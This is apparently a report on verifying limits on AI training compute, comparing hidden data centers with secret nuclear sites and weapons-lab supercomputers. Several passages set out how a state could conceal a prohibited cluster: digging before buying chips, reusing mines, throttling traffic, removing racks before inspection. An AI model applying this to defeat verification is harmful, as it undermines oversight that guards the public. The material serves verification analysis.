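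Iran says monitoring cannot resume while the US president is threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, and demanded that the IAEA keep what it learns confidential. A state asked to declare its AI clusters could object on similar grounds, citing Fordow, which inspectors had examined in detail before Iran's enemies bombed it.

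Even in Iran, one of the most closely watched countries in the world, inspectors do not know the exact location of a fourth enrichment plant. Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but seventeen months after the declaration, the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

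### Pickaxe Mountain

In 2020 Iran announced that it would build an underground hall for assembling centrifuges near Natanz, after an explosion wrecked a workshop on the surface. The site, known as Pickaxe Mountain, is 2 km south of the enrichment plant. The IAEA has asked for information and access, and Iran has reportedly never answered.

CSIS followed the site through six years of satellite images, comparing how strongly the ground reflected radar from one pass to the next. Concrete, walls and vehicles reflect much more than flat desert does. Heavy construction lasted until April 2024, and a quieter period followed. Since January 2026, activity on the roads has been higher than at any time since work began. The radar reflections grew stronger while the area of bare soil shrank, which suggests paving and traffic rather than new digging. Sharper photographs from July and August 2026 show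 new concrete around the entrances and workers flattening or removing the spoil heaps. CSIS concludes that the builders are probably now fitting out the inside.

The images do not show what Iran is installing inside Pickaxe Mountain. Ben-Yishai (2026) says in *Why the US and Israel have not struck Iran’s Pickaxe Mountain* that Western intelligence has tracked centrifuges going in since the autumn of 2025. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this. It saw only construction vehicles and no tightening of security inside the site, so it doubts that enrichment has begun. The depth is also uncertain. Estimates of 80 to 100 meters are based on the amount of excavated material, but a level tunnel produces as much of it as a sloping one of the same length.

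Analysts have also disagreed about the pace of the work. CSIS judged from images taken up to September 2025 that Iran had stepped up construction since the June strikes. In *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) saw no expansion or acceleration over the same months.

Outsiders have known the location of Pickaxe Mountain for six years and still do not know its purpose. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has said that satellite images can't settle the question and that inspectors should, but his government keeps inspectors out. The example site's purpose would be easier to identify, because an AI cluster needs far more power and cooling than a centrifuge hall, which can manage with as much as a large office building uses.

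### Power, heat and floor area

An early Iranian centrifuge draws perhaps 100 watts. Doubling that to allow for pumps, cooling and lights gives, for Fordow as planned,

3,000 × 200 watts = 0.6 MW

The example site needs about 170 times as much power as Fordow and has to remove 170 times as much heat. Removing Fordow's heat with air that warms by 15 K would take a flow of 33 cubic meters a second, and a shaft about 2 meters across would be enough to carry it. Natanz would have drawn about 10 MW with all 50,000 centrifuges.

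Fordow's centrifuges and the example site's racks need similar floor areas. Natanz had 1 to 1.3 square meters of floor per centrifuge, and at that density Fordow's machines would take up 3,000 to 3,900 square meters. The racks need 3,850 square meters. An analyst who saw only the spoil from the two halls could confuse them, although the cluster needs much more room for transformers and heat exchangers.

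| | Fordow as planned | 100 MW example site |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | About 3,000 centrifuges | About 770 racks of accelerators |
| Power and heat | 0.6 MW | 100 MW |
| Cooling air, warmed by 15 K | 33 m³ a second | 5,500 m³ a second |
| Or cooling water, warmed by 10 K | 14 liters a second | 2,400 liters a second |
| Floor for the machines | 3,000 to 3,900 m² | 3,850 m² |
| Residue inside | Uranium particles | None |
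| Running time before it matters | About two years per bomb | Three hours to 117 days, depending on the cap |

The two-year estimate comes from Iran Watch's *Fordow's Nuclear Potential* (2009), which assumed that the centrifuges would perform no better than Iran's did at the time. The US government expected Fordow to produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, which would have required four times the output.

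A cluster that drew no more power than Fordow could run about 600 H100-equivalents. It would exceed the strictest proposed cap on a training run in about 20 days, but would need 53 years to reach the loosest cap. Fordow is therefore a fair model for the small clusters that a strict agreement would ban. To violate a looser agreement, a country would need a far more conspicuous site.

Enrichment plants were once conspicuous too, because they used so much electricity. Charles Reeves found the one in the Urals from its 1,000 MW power supply. It pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, which takes roughly 50 times as much electricity as doing the same enrichment with modern centrifuges. Centrifuge plants use too little electricity to be found this way. AI chips are also becoming more efficient, but more slowly. If each generation cuts the energy per operation by 40 percent, as Nvidia's GB200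 did compared with the H100, a 50-fold saving would take seven or eight generations.

### Supplies, staff and residue

AI chips are easier for a verifier to count than centrifuges. Iran makes centrifuges in its own workshops, which inspectors have had no access to since February 2021, so the IAEA can't say how many Iran has. No country could make 100,000 advanced accelerators in a workshop, because they come from a few very expensive factories, whose owners keep sales records. But accelerators have many innocent uses, so a purchase of several thousand does not attract the suspicion that an order for centrifuge parts would.

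Supply records help only if the supplier reports honestly. In 1991 Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. The agency learned of the import about 12 years later, after repeatedly questioning the country that had sold them. A chip exporter that wanted to help a country hide a data center could be equally slow to answer.

Neither an enrichment plant nor an AI data center needs many people once it is running. A 100 MW commercial data center typically employs 100 to 200 people, and a plant with 3,000 centrifuges probably needs a similar number. Many more people elsewhere know part of the secret. Iran's centrifuge researchers had worked in Tehran for about five years before the world heard of Natanz, and one of their workshops, at the Kalaye Electric Company, soon became a problem for Iran. Researchers who use a hidden cluster can work from an office in another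 city without knowing where the computers are, but they would still know roughly how much computing power they had and might wonder why it was not on any register.

Uranium enrichment and AI computing differ most in what they leave behind. Enrichment plants leak tiny amounts of uranium gas, and particles too small to see settle on floors, pipes and clothing. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of single particles. By 2009, samples from Natanz had shown particles enriched to at most 4.4 percent, consistent with Iran's statement that it kept enrichment below 5 percent.

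Kalaye shows how hard the particles are to remove. The IAEA asked to take samples there in February 2003, and Iran refused. Iran had renovated the building by the time inspectors took samples in August, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. The tests accounted for some of the 1.9 kg of gas missing from two cylinders, a loss Iran had blamed on leaking valves.

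Computing leaves no such residue. The operator can erase the disks and carry the model away, since a model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A crew that moved 40 racks a day could empty the example site in under three weeks. Inspectors reached Fordow 35 days after Iran's letter, and after the same delay they would find no racks at the example site. They would still see transformers for 100 MW and cooling pipes leading to rows of empty floor, since those take much longer to remove. That equipment would be good evidence that the hall had held computers, but not of what the computers had done.

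### Other secret nuclear sites

Iraq is the most troubling precedent for the example site because its secret plants used a lot of electricity. In the 1980s Iraq enriched uranium with calutrons, which use huge electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes. The main plant, at Tarmiya near Baghdad, had no visible power supply because a buried cable fed it from a 150 MW substation several kilometers away, and it had no security fence of its own because it stood inside a larger military zone. Inspectors learned this after the 1991 Gulf War. American planners had started the war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors eventually identified about twenty.

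After the Gulf War, a defector told the Americans about Iraq's calutrons. In June 1991, inspectors were refused entry to a base at Fallujah, but they saw trucks carrying the calutron magnets out through another gate. They photographed the convoy while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. If the trucks had carried racks of computers, a few hours' delay would have made the inspection nearly useless.

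Syria's reactor at Al Kibar stood on open ground, but it went undetected for most of its construction because the builders had disguised its shape. Libya began buying centrifuges in 1997 from a smuggling network that Western agencies later penetrated. It gave up its program in December 2003, two months after a shipload of parts was seized.

North Korea's newest suspected enrichment plant, at its Yongbyon nuclear center, became public much faster. Construction began in mid-December 2024 (CSIS, 2026), and in June 2025 the IAEA publicly noted that the building resembled a known enrichment site at Kangson (UN News, 2025). But the building stands in the open, at a place that analysts photograph constantly, and images show its generators and cooling units.

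The table gives the latest date by which outsiders knew or strongly suspected each site's purpose. Governments may have known earlier than they admitted.

| Site or program | Work began | Purpose known by | Longest gap | Main means of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk-26, Soviet Union | 1950 | 1965 | 15 years | Defectors, returned prisoners, aerial photographs |
| Project 816, China | 1967 | 2010 | 43 years | China opened it to tourists |
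| Calutron program, Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector, then inspectors after a war |
| Centrifuge program, Libya | 1997 | 2003 | 6 years | Spies in the supply network, a seized cargo |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exile group, probably intelligence too |
| Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs taken inside |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Several states' intelligence, including the design |
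| New building at Yongbyon, North Korea | 2024 | 2025 | 6 months | Satellites |

The median gap is six years. Satellites exposed only the building at Yongbyon without help from other sources. In the other cases, they mostly confirmed or located what people had already reported, or showed a site that nobody could yet explain.

### Sites missing from the record

A table like this can include only sites that somebody found, so it can't establish the detection rate. If outsiders found eight secret sites, the rate is 80 percent if states built ten and 50 percent if they built sixteen, but the table would look the same in both cases. Recent entries are also bound to show short gaps, because a site started in 2020 and kept secret for as long as Krasnoyarsk-26 would not appear until 2035.

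The bias is smaller where a government has fallen or opened its archives, because outsiders can then compare what they knew with a nearly complete list. By 1965, US intelligence had identified every Soviet center that made material for bombs, but outsiders did very badly at finding Iraq's sites. A wide range of detection rates is plausible because these two cases had opposite results.

States that build a bomb usually test it or let others know, so nuclear programs also tend to be discovered eventually. The small number of surprise nuclear powers is therefore some evidence that few large programs have stayed hidden. South Africa, a partial exception, built six bombs, dismantled them and admitted it only in 1993, although other governments had long suspected it. There is no such check on a hidden AI cluster, because a state could use a prohibited model for years without outsiders being able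 to tell where, or even whether, the state had trained it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful. The older inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but in every known case the country gave up its weapons program or others discovered it before it produced a bomb. The stronger system introduced after Iraq has had no known major failure. Inspectors under both systems have relied on tips from national intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. For the reasons above, some failures may remain undiscovered, and Baker counts Iraq among the near misses.

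The record also supports a less hopeful reading, which matters more for AI. Outsiders found these sites years late and mostly through human sources, which a verifier cannot count on. A secret enrichment plant can run for months or years before it has made enough uranium for a bomb, so finding it soon after start-up may still be in time. But even under the loosest cap, others would have to find the example AI site during construction or within about four months of its start.

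Five of the eight cases meet that standard: Libya, Natanz, Al Kibar, Fordow and the building at Yongbyon were all discovered before anyone knew them to be producing nuclear material in quantity. The example site would give searchers much stronger traces of heat and power than any of those five did. But Tarmiya had a larger power supply than the example site, and a few kilometers of buried cable and a military zone were enough to hide its purpose.

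## Build time and the ageing of AI chips

A state that has to dig a new site out of solid rock may spend years doing so while AI chips improve. Some people doubt that a hardened site is worth building, because other states would notice the work or the finished cluster would be too far behind to matter. Whether they are right depends on how much longer a cavern takes to build than an ordinary data center, and on when the state has to buy the chips.

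### Surface data centers

The fastest large project on record is Colossus in Memphis. Nvidia says that it and xAI built the site in 122 days and that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived. According to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, xAI doubled the original 100,000 chips in another 92 days. But xAI had moved into a former appliance factory, so the 122 days don't include constructing the building.

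*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates how long a new 100 MW data center takes in ten countries, from the announcement or start of construction until the first chips run. The estimate is 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany, and the paper allows another year to reach full power. The American figure is the average of two estimates, 18 months for sites that generate their own power and 30 for sites that wait for the grid. Individual projects vary much more. OpenAI had the first 147 MW running at Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, while a 100 MW site in Mumbai opened six years after its owner bought the land.

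Much of the delay comes from permits and grid connections. A government can waive permits for its own secret project, but it would still face equipment shortages. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that turbines ordered in 2025 were due between 2028 and 2030, and that American building sites were short of electricians and pipefitters.

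### A new cavern, stage by stage

Crews at a physics laboratory in South Dakota recently dug three caverns about 1.5 km underground for a neutrino experiment called DUNE. They spent about two years blasting and removing close to 800,000 tons of rock, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Excavation of Colossal Caverns for Fermilab's DUNE Experiment Completed*. That is roughly 270,000 cubic meters, or 11,000 a month.

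Fermilab (2024), which runs the project, says the excavation took three years, which lowers the average to 7,500 cubic meters a month. The crews had to take heavy machines apart, lower them through an old mine shaft and put them back together. They also bored a quarter-mile ventilation shaft before the main digging, according to Sanford Underground Research Facility's *LBNF/DUNE excavation achieves a gem of a milestone*. The builders of the ice hockey hall at Gjøvik, who could work from a hillside, averaged about 15,500 cubic meters a month. At these rates, excavating the example site's 92,000 cubic meters would take 6 to 12 months.

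The crews also have to tunnel to where the halls will be. With one blast a day and 4 meters of progress per blast, a 700-meter entrance tunnel takes about six months. The crews install most of the roof bolts and sprayed concrete as they go, and the floors and drains afterward. For the last stage, Epoch AI assumes that a surface site needs 150 days after the roof is finished to fit out the interior, install the racks, connect the network and begin operating.

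| Stage | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance tunnel | 6 months | 700 m at 4 m a day |
| Halls and roof supports | 6 to 12 months | Rates at Gjøvik and in South Dakota |
| Floors, drains and remaining lining | 3 months | A rough guess |
| Cooling, wiring, racks and network | 5 months | Epoch AI's assumption for surface sites |
| Total | 20 to 26 months | |
| Power supply, built at the same time | 18 to 34 months | American sites with their own generators; Dominion's line in Stafford County |

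On these figures, the first chips could be running two to three years after digging starts, which is within the normal range for a surface data center. Setting up the power supply may take longer than the excavation. A host with a suitable old mine could skip digging the tunnel and halls, leaving about eight months of work if power and cooling water were already there.

The estimate assumes that nothing goes wrong, but underground projects often run into problems. The fault at Cheyenne Mountain delayed construction by more than a year, and China gave up on Project 816 after 17 years. Secrecy also slows the work. A host that cut its truck traffic by three quarters to attract less attention would need two to four years for the halls alone.

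Fitting out a cavern can take longer than digging it. Fermilab finished the South Dakota caverns in 2024 and hopes to have the first detector working before the end of 2028. But a detector filled with 17,000 tons of liquid argon is much harder to assemble than rows of server racks. Tencent shortened the work inside its hill by using prefabricated modules resembling shipping containers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*.

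Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, so an extra year would not ruin the project financially. This estimate is for a company that rents out computing power. A state racing a rival might care far more about losing a year.

### How quickly a fixed cluster falls behind

If the world's AI computing power grows by the same factor every year, a cluster that never changes loses its share at a steady rate:

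share = starting share ÷ (yearly growth factor)^years

If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, a cluster that starts with 1 percent of it has 1% ÷ 2.5³, or about 0.064 percent, after three years.

The factor of 2.5, from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is roughly how fast the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown since 2024. But the cluster's share depends on the installed stock, which is everything sold so far minus what owners have scrapped. Stock and sales grow at the same rate only if sales have been growing steadily for a long time. Sales had grown about sixfold in 2023, so the stock was still growing faster than sales in 2025. The stock tripled that year, while newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the stock's growth over a year at 2.6 times, so 2.5 is now a fair figure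 for both.

The difference matters if the growth stops. When sales rise 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's chips make up 60 percent of the stock. If annual sales then stayed flat, the stock would keep growing and the hidden cluster's share of it would keep shrinking, but more slowly. The table shows how a starting share of 1 percent would change. The 3.3 in the second row is Epoch AI's older estimate of growth since 2022.

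| World computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.40% | 0.16% | 0.064% |
| Grows 3.3-fold a year | 0.30% | 0.09% | 0.028% |
| Sales stay at the latest year's level | 0.63% | 0.45% | 0.36% |
| Nobody adds any chips | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The example site's 100,000 H100-equivalents would start as less than 1 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put that total at more than 15 million in early 2026. Another year of 2.6-fold growth would bring it to about 39 million, and the site's share would then be about 0.26 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped enough of Google's AI chips to fill the example site every four or five days.

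The site falls behind the largest data centers even faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest single site doubles every seven months, or grows 35-fold in three years. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at one site in January 2028, 37 times as many as the example site.

A small share can still be enough to train a powerful model. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Under the same assumptions as before, the example site could repeat it in two months. But the computing used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for three years, a leading run would take 125 times as much, and the example site would need 20 years to complete it. So if others are free to keep building, a hidden cluster of fixed size soon becomes too small to train the most capable models.

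### Digging first and buying the chips last

The chips need not age during construction. Even in commercial projects, they usually arrive at the end, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out. A host could spend three years digging a cavern before acquiring any chips, then install the newest ones.

This order of work is awkward for a verifier because the longest stage, the digging, looks like any other tunneling. The stage that would reveal a data center takes about five months, and at Colossus the part of this stage involving racks took under three weeks. A large stock of idle chips would not look suspicious at first either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a gap of several months between the sale of chips and their use.

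The host could also begin building before an agreement exists, when no one has to declare anything or is checking tunnels for data centers. If only the fitting out remained when the agreement took effect, the host could do most of that 150-day job within the 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for handing over the first register. Other states could search old satellite images for large excavations with heavy power connections. They could also write the agreement to require parties to declare such caverns even when they are empty.

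Starting construction early makes it harder to leave buying the chips until last. If the agreement tracks new chips from the factory, the host has to get its accelerators before the agreement takes effect, and may have to store them until the cavern is ready. The chips would become outdated in storage unless the agreement had stopped everyone else from moving to newer ones.

### What a freeze changes

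If an agreement stops all parties from adding AI chips and caps the size of training runs, the hidden cluster keeps its share, as in the last row of the table. Two years in storage would not make its chips any worse relative to other parties' chips, so the host loses much less by excavating slowly and carefully than it would in an open race.

The cluster also no longer has to match ever larger training runs elsewhere. If everyone else kept to the strictest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, the host could repeat Grok 4's training run in two months, using 500 times as much computing as the cap allows.

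Better algorithms would let the same chips do more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Those figures can't be applied directly to training, and part of the fall comes from cheaper computing. Suppose, more cautiously, that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year. After three years, the example site could do what would take 2.7 million H100-equivalents today, more than any data center had in 2026.

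Under a freeze, progress might be slower than that, because researchers test new methods by running large experiments. The host could still use everything others published, and would have a large cluster to try it on.

Chip aging is thus a good reason to dismiss a hidden cluster only when there is no agreement. A verifier works under an agreement that has frozen the competition, so the time a host needs to build no longer makes the cluster obsolete, though it still gives others a chance to notice.

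### Repairs and replacement

Chips keep breaking during a freeze. Their typical lifespan is likely three to six years, according to Epoch AI. At the rate of Meta's training run, the example site would have about 47 interruptions a day. If every interruption destroyed a chip, the site would lose about 17 percent of its chips a year. The true loss must be much smaller, because technicians fix many faults without replacing a chip and some interruptions come from software.

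Even at the upper-limit loss rate, the site would lose only about 5,500 chips in a 117-day run to the loosest cap. Replacements, shipped as complete eight-chip servers, would fit in fewer than 20 trucks. The host could bring them in before the run began, so the verifier can't count on seeing a stream of deliveries. Spares matter more over several years, particularly if the agreement has cut off the supply of new chips. But even without spares, a site losing chips at a fifth of the upper-limit rate would still have about 90 percent of them after three years.

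Staff are harder to do without. If each interruption kept two technicians busy for two hours, 47 interruptions a day would fill about 24 eight-hour shifts, and the site would need perhaps 35 technicians to allow for days off. Shine's *Tencent opens big data center in Guizhou* reports that Tencent's caves need no staff from day to day, but they were built to store data, so one failed link there doesn't interrupt a job spread over thousands of chips.

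Keeping people out of a data center might reduce hardware faults. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers on the seabed for two years in a sealed capsule filled with nitrogen. Teague and colleagues report that fewer than 1 percent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the nitrogen prevented corrosion and no one was there to bump the equipment. But the capsule held no AI accelerators, and nitrogen would not prevent the optical link failures that disrupt large clusters. An operator who kept technicians out would need many spare chips and connections.

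Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace their chips every four years. The example site would then need about 80 truckloads of racks, or fewer than two a month if the host spreads them over the four years. Replacement would slow the fall in the site's share of the world's computing power but not stop it, because the site is limited to 100 MW. The GB200 provides about 1.7 times as much computing per watt as the H100. Two such improvements in three years would raise the site's computing power 2.8-fold, while the world's grew almost 16-fold. A starting share of 1 percent would fall to 0.18 percent, compared with 0.064 percent without replacement.

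### Whether newer racks fit an older cavern

Newer racks are not much bigger than old ones, so they would fit in the halls, but they are harder to cool. Racks in ordinary data centers commonly draw about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, and fans can cool them. By the formula for air cooling, a 130-kilowatt rack needs about 7 cubic meters of air a second if the air warms by 15 K. That air would have to move at more than 5 meters a second through the front of a cabinet 60 centimeters wide and 2.2 meters high. For a 600-kilowatt rack, it would have to move at the speed of a storm wind, 25 meters a second.

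Operators of such racks therefore pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips. A 130-kilowatt rack needs about 3 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10 K, and a 600-kilowatt rack needs about 14. A host that had planned for water cooling could run larger pipes and cables to fewer racks. It could keep its main pumps, heat exchangers and outfall, because the total load would still be 100 MW. An outside analyst might see only a few weeks of truck traffic.

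Converting a cavern built for air-cooled servers to water cooling would require new pipework throughout, and probably a new water intake or cooling towers. The warm vents on the hillside would cool as water carried the heat away instead, so thermal images from before and after the work could reveal the upgrade.

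## Computers at weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and military bases

A state can keep a cluster away from foreign inspectors without building it underground. The United States and China already run large computers at weapons laboratories, intelligence agencies and military sites. Many of these closed sites are well known, and some of their computers could train large AI models.

### El Capitan

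El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is the best-documented of these machines. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on computer simulations to judge whether its aging warheads would still work. El Capitan's main purpose is to run these simulations, according to NNSA (2024), the agency in charge of the warheads. Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025) reports that scientists can include manufacturing flaws and hostile conditions in their models, and the laboratory also plans to use the machine for AI.

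El Capitan has 44,544 of AMD's MI300A processors, four to a server, and draws up to 34.8 MW, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*. It fits in 87 cabinets, which works out at 400 kilowatts each, about three times as much as each rack in the example site's base case. The power comes from the local grid, according to Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025). Livermore has power for more computers because in 2022 it finished raising the supply to its main computing building from 45 to 85 MW.

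### How large a model El Capitan could train

AMD rates the MI300A at 980.6 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, within 1 percent of an H100. If the machine trained a model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 35 percent of its top speed, it would perform

44,544 × 980.6 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is about twelve times the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024, based on Wasil and colleagues' figure. El Capitan uses about a third as much electricity as the example site, and its processors provide 44 percent of the site's computing power, equivalent to about 44,100 H100s.

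The 35 percent is a reasonable guess. In 2023 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested training models of up to a trillion parameters on Frontier, an older supercomputer with AMD chips and the same kind of network, and reached 32 to 38 percent of top speed. But they used at most 3,072 processors, and nobody has published a comparable test on all of El Capitan. On a benchmark that allows most of the arithmetic to use short number formats, El Capitan has reached 16.7 exaflops (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second), which is 38 percent of its 16-bit peak.

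The table shows how long El Capitan would take to reach the caps in the proposed agreements. The last column uses the more generous assumption from the earlier estimates for the example site.

| Size of run | Why it matters | 16-bit, 35% of top speed | 8-bit, 50% of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring starts, in Scher and colleagues' draft | 11 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited in the same draft | 18 hours | 6 hours |
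| 10^25 FLOP | Miotti and Aguirre require a license | 8 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | xAI's training run for Grok 4 | 1 year | 4 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and Aguirre prohibit it | 2 years | 9 months |

The proposals that limit a cluster's speed would treat El Capitan differently. It runs at 4.4 × 10^19 operations a second. Miotti would prohibit it because that is over four times his limit, while Aguirre would allow it with a license.

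El Capitan could not keep up with the leading AI companies. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, those of late 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and El Capitan would need roughly four to ten years to complete one. It would matter far more under an agreement that limited everyone else's training runs to 10^24 FLOP, because it could exceed that in a day.

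### Simulation supercomputers and AI clusters

Physicists simulating explosions need more precise arithmetic than AI developers do. A simulation advances in many small steps, each starting from the previous result, so rounding errors can accumulate. Physicists therefore mostly use 64-bit numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. AI training tolerates errors much better because later adjustments to the model can correct earlier ones, so 16-bit numbers with two or three significant digits are usually enough.

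Supercomputer rankings can mislead a verifier because they list speeds in 64-bit arithmetic. El Capitan's advertised peak is 2.79 exaflops. Dividing that by the 16-bit speed of an H100 gives an equivalent of 2,800 H100s. The true figure is 16 times as high, because El Capitan's MI300A chips are much faster in 16-bit arithmetic.

Supercomputers built for simulations differ less from AI clusters in their networks than in their arithmetic. In many simulations, each chip mostly exchanges data with the chips that handle neighboring parts of the simulated object, while training has to combine results from all the chips at every step. Each processor in El Capitan has a connection of 200 gigabits a second, half the usual speed in H100 clusters. El Capitan's fastest links join only the four processors in a server, whereas those in Nvidia's GB200 racks join 72. Training a very large model would therefore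 be less efficient on El Capitan, but its connections are still far faster than the 25 gigabits a second at which the draft treaty counts separate servers as one cluster.

AI companies wrote much of their training software for Nvidia's chips. The most common tools now run on AMD's chips too, so adapting software is more likely to delay a weapons laboratory with AMD chips than to prevent it from training a model. The laboratory would also need training text and people who knew how to run a large training job.

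The greatest obstacle to training a model on a weapons laboratory's computer may be its other users. Livermore shares El Capitan with the two other weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, according to Livermore Chamber's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's El Capitan verified as the world's fastest supercomputer*. Ninety days of training on the whole machine would take a quarter of the weapons program's annual computing time. But a tenth of the machine, running for a year, would perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the level at which Miotti and Aguirre require a license. Outside observers would notice little difference, because the machine draws tens of megawatts whether it is simulating warheads or training a model.

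The newest laboratory machines use chips that Nvidia and AMD designed mainly for AI. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Equinox, due in 2026, was to have 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and Solstice, due later, 100,000. Solstice would have two and a half times the example site's computing power, counting each processor as 2.5 H100-equivalents, the rate for the GB200. Argonne mostly does open research, but the department also announced Mission, a classified machine for Los Alamos that was to use Nvidia's next generation of chips and start work in 2027. Los Alamos already had Venado, a smaller machine with about 2,500 Nvidia accelerators. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. Using a finished model takes far less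 computing than training one, but it brings AI engineers and software into the laboratories.

Simulation machines have become good at training AI models, but some AI chips have become worse at traditional simulation. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 34 trillion for an H100. If a state bought thousands of Blackwell Ultras and said they were for simulating warheads, a verifier would have reason to doubt it. This wouldn't prove the claim false, because programmers can combine many lower-precision calculations to produce 64-bit results.

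### Intelligence agencies' data centers

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a data center on the grounds of a National Guard base at Bluffdale, Utah. It opened around 2014 and was planned to have a 65 MW power supply. The agency built it largely to store and process data, so its power supply is a poor measure of its ability to train AI. If the NSA replaced the equipment, 65 MW could run about 65,000 H100-equivalents by the 10 MW rule.

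When reporters asked the city of Bluffdale for the water bills of the NSA's site there, the NSA objected that anyone who knew the water use could work out the site's computing power. In 2014 a Utah state committee ordered the city to release the records anyway. The NSA was partly right, and this matters for verification. Cooling towers evaporate about 35 tonnes of water a day for each megawatt of heat, so a site running at 65 MW would need about 2,300 tonnes a day. A bill for half that amount would suggest that the site was running at half power, if it had no other way to get rid of heat. The bill would not show which chips the site had or what they were doing.

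Public records also exposed two data centers at the Warrenton Training Center in Virginia, a classified communications complex that serves the CIA and the NSA. The first became public in 2015 because Vadata, an Amazon subsidiary, had applied for tax exemptions on the $200 million project. DatacenterDynamics reported that a local news site found the second in a 100-page environmental assessment in the Warrenton public library. The document listed about 27 prefabricated data modules, up to 15 diesel generators of 3 MW each, and chillers that release heat to the air. The builders would clear 10 to 15 acres of dense forest and leave a 500-foot-wide belt of trees around the site. The center's spokeswoman said little about it except that it is on federal property.

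The 45 MW of generators set a rough upper limit on the second data center's power use. If it were full of accelerators, it could run at most about 45,000 H100-equivalents, close to El Capitan's total. But a training cluster can run with very little backup power, so this much backup suggests that the data center's users need it to stay on during a power cut. The trees would hide the site from the road but not from satellites.

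These disclosures depended on American law and local reporters, so a verifier could not expect to find a similar document in a library in a closed Chinese or Russian city.

### China's supercomputers

The TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers, relies on owners to submit their own results. China largely stopped entering its fastest new machines after the United States restricted sales to Chinese supercomputing centers. In 2021 the US Commerce Department added seven Chinese supercomputing organizations to its trade blacklist, saying they supported military modernization. Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, which outside specialists believed had passed one exaflop, stayed off the TOP500. China's National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the armed forces, developed the Tianhe series.

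The machines were unlisted but not completely secret. Chinese scientists described OceanLight's processors in research papers, and a team that used it won the field's main prize in 2021. Other Chinese researchers used about 37 million of its processor cores to test training an AI model with trillions of parameters, and reported a speed of about one exaflop. At that rate OceanLight would pass the strictest proposed cap in 12 days. The papers showed that the machine existed and could train AI models, but not what else its owners used it for.

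In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine took first place in the TOP500 ranking with a score of 2.198 exaflops, and El Capitan fell to second. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes LineShine as previously unlisted. The machine uses about 42.2 MW and has only conventional processors, with none of the graphics chips common in AI, according to Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026).

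LineShine is probably much less useful for AI than its rank suggests. If its processors ran no faster with 16-bit numbers than with longer ones, its peak of 2.736 exaflops would equal that of only about 2,800 H100s. If they ran four times as fast, a normal gain for such chips, it would equal that of about 11,000.

| Machine | Power | H100-equivalents | 90 days at 35% of top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
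| LineShine | 42 MW | 2,800 to 11,000 | 0.7 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
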